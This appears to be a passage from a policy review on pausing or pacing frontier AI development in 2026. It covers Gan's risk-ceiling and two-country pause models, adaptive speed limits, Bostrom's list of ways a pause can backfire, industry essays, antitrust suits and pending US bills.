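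All of these figures rest on judgments. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the year's lead come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the same group's guess that a good system of risk assessment would cut the danger from 75 to 40 percent. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Gan also reports much lower estimates of the danger, including medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers.

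The policy also depends on lessons from today's models applying to much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as capability rose, doing safety research first would require higher productivity than assumed. Gan finds that a later pause can then be better, provided the danger has not already passed the ceiling.

A monthly ceiling also protects less than it seems to. Thirty months at exactly 4.9 percent would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The safety-first policy does much better only because it stays far below the ceiling most of the time. A limit on cumulative hazard would restrict the total risk directly, although assessors would still have to estimate a danger that nobody can observe.

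### A limit that moves with the evidence

In Gan's model, the government commits itself before it learns how well safety research works, whereas Koh and Sanguanmoo study a regulator who can adjust the rule as evidence arrives. In their model, a firm decides how far to expand a technology and cannot reverse any expansion. The firm learns about the danger by expanding and by waiting, and it may know more than the regulator. Its interests differ from the public's because it bears too little of the harm or receives too much of the gain.

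Their solution is an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator works out how far it would expand the technology at each date if it were in charge and had only its own information, then forbids the firm from going further. Suppose the regulator would start at 10 percent of full scale and move to 40 percent after a year if tests went well. After good tests, even a reckless firm cannot exceed 40 percent, but a firm with private evidence of danger can stay at 10. If the tests go badly, the limit stays at 10 percent.

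Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule has a better worst case than the adaptive limit, whatever the firm knows and however strongly it favours expansion. Under this limit, the public does at least as well as if the regulator controlled the technology directly, because a firm chooses to go slower than the limit only when it has learned something that makes caution worthwhile. The adaptive limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would never later want to replace. This matters because a firm that expects the government to abandon its rule has a reason to ignore it or lobby against it.

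The result is a good argument against fixed timetables, but the model has only one firm, so it doesn't solve the problem of a race. The result also depends on the quality of the evidence. The regulator should therefore raise the limit based on the results of demanding tests, since years without accidents provide little evidence about a danger that appears only above a threshold.

### Why a mutual pause gets harder to sustain

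A national limit leaves foreign developers free to continue. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a second country that starts six months behind the leader and initially gets 81 percent of its progress by copying the leader's advances. If the leader halts, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because it has less left to copy as the gap closes.

In this scenario, the global risk of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, spent on safety research, lowers it to 29 percent. But a risk ceiling in the leading country raises the global risk to 97 percent, even though it makes that country's own AI safer. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end, when the technology is most dangerous, which lets the unregulated follower catch up. The AI Futures Project prefers a ceiling because it slows progress most at that stage. That reasoning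 is sound for a single country or under an international agreement, but Gan's result is a serious objection to using a ceiling alone against a determined rival.

If both countries pause for 24 months, the global risk falls to 7 percent. (This assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger for both. If the follower still has to complete its own development, the risk is 79 percent.) Each country would nevertheless like to advance secretly while the other waits. Gan gives each country 2.5 units of value if both pause, 1.0 if they race, and 3.2 if it cheats without a response. A cheat whom the other country catches in time ends up in a race, so cheating doesn't pay if the chance of being caught, q, satisfies

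3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q ≤ 2.5,

which requires q to be at least 32 percent.

That is not a demanding standard at first. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. Inspectors then have less time to find it, and the countries must pay for more inspections to keep the chance of detection at 32 percent:

| Months since the pause began | Months a cheat needs to catch up | Cost of inspections to each country |
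|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

Each country gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so neither will accept inspections whose burden exceeds that gain. The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

Gan finds that the pause can last 25.5 months if both countries also commit to the same safety research and inspectors can verify it. Halving the cost of inspections would sustain the pause until at least month 31.8 of a planned 36, and doubling the cost would rule it out from the start. Rivals that are closer in computing power have less time to respond. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and two such rivals could not reach an agreement at the original cost of inspections.

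The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. When he replaces them with risks taken from the scenario itself, the agreement can work only between about month 6 and month 10. By comparison, the pause in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario lasts five years. The mechanism is more convincing than any of the dates. In the model, a secret programme speeds up only because computing power grows, which suggests that a pause on training is incomplete without a limit on new chips.

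### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, might do harm, but he doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. Most work through one of four mechanisms.

Under a slowdown, development may move to where it is harder to control, such as less cooperative countries, secret laboratories, or military programmes exempt from the rules. Supporters of an American slowdown reply that it would slow China as well, since Chinese companies learn from American models and algorithms. Better security would slow China further. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's advances lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. This argument justifies a slowdown of around a year, but it doesn't justify an indefinite one or a military exemption.

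People remain exposed to existing AI during a pause. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so developers could advance very rapidly once the pause ends, before society has had any practice with intermediate systems. A government can reduce this danger by limiting the growth of computing power or by keeping a speed limit after the pause. Gan's safety-first policy uses the extra computing power for protection and then resumes development at the original speed.

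People may ignore later warnings after a premature pause or a predicted disaster that doesn't happen. Badly written rules may produce paperwork instead of safety, and a bitter campaign may unite the industry against all regulation. The best response to these risks is to tie restrictions to measured capabilities and try them on a small scale first. The AI Futures Project adds that early practice would teach officials how to impose stricter limits competently. Waiting for certainty is also risky because, as *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues, safety work takes time at every stage even if AI does most of it.

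Finally, a temporary pause may become permanent, or governments may use its enforcement powers to control their citizens. An expiry date or a clear condition for restarting would help. A pause by a company that is ahead of its rivals carries little of this risk, since it ends when they catch up, but Bostrom thinks any present lead is only a few months. A strict worldwide ban carries the most risk because it leaves nowhere for development to continue. As a compromise, he suggests that the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. If Gan is right about the timing, such an agreement is more likely to collapse early than to last forever.

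### The proposals of 2026

The AI Futures Project published its proposals in August 2026, a week after the AI employees' appeal to the government. It proposed a temporary pause, followed by rules reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research. Publication matters because regulators can't easily tell safety research from capabilities research. A company that had to publish its results would gain little by disguising capabilities research as safety research, since its competitors would benefit too.

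An alternative is to bar companies from using their newest models for AI research, for example by allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Such a rule has little effect if AI barely speeds up research and a large effect if AI speeds it up dramatically, so people who disagree about the danger might still agree on the rule. In Gan's two-country scenario, however, a lag of this kind also raises the global risk, from 80 to 87 percent.

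For the long term, the group prefers the risk ceiling. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk each company would pose in the coming period, and the government would cap it. The group admits that a risk of 1 percent a month is enormously high compared with other industries. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. That hourly risk is about 14,000 times lower, and the disaster would be far smaller. The group also warns that companies would press assessors for low estimates and that a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it disliked. Rules based on shares of computing power are cruder but harder to manipulate.

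The authors agree that strict limits should apply once AI can fully automate software engineering. They disagree about whether to impose them immediately.

The following month Amodei, who runs one of the companies those limits would bind, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that spending more on preventing harm is no longer enough, and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that prevention can keep up. He expects progress to seem fast even then. According to Gan, Amodei thinks slowing down could allow a year or two for safety research and testing.

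*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel from November, proposes principles for legislation and describes voluntary steps Anthropic has taken towards them. Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train and inspect their models, and on whether they are willing or required to hold a model back. He rejects the comparison of AI to a dice roll with fixed odds.

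The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly when Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he criticises Amodei's comparison of METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Bank supervision works because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR can't.

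Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that monitoring is useful even without penalties, since a firm may stop if it can see that its rival has stopped. But this works only among firms that would rather stop together than continue, and penalties are needed for the others. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI and democratic governments should set the rules.

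### What governments and courts have done

The American government has already delayed the use of some models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. An executive order that month called for companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but described the arrangement as voluntary. These measures affect when people can use a model but do not limit how fast a company develops the next one.

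Companies that try to slow down together face a legal risk. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

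Customers do have something to lose, as Gan's figures for lost services show, but public support for a policy is quite different from a secret deal to restrict supply. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and proposes other ways to structure safety talks. In *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded also opposed a formal exemption, although they welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that required every company to slow down would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because they would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with one another.

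Congress had not passed such a law by 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but not before developing it or using it internally.

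The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the pacing proposals. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In Gan's scenario, companies working at full speed would finish all their development in that time.
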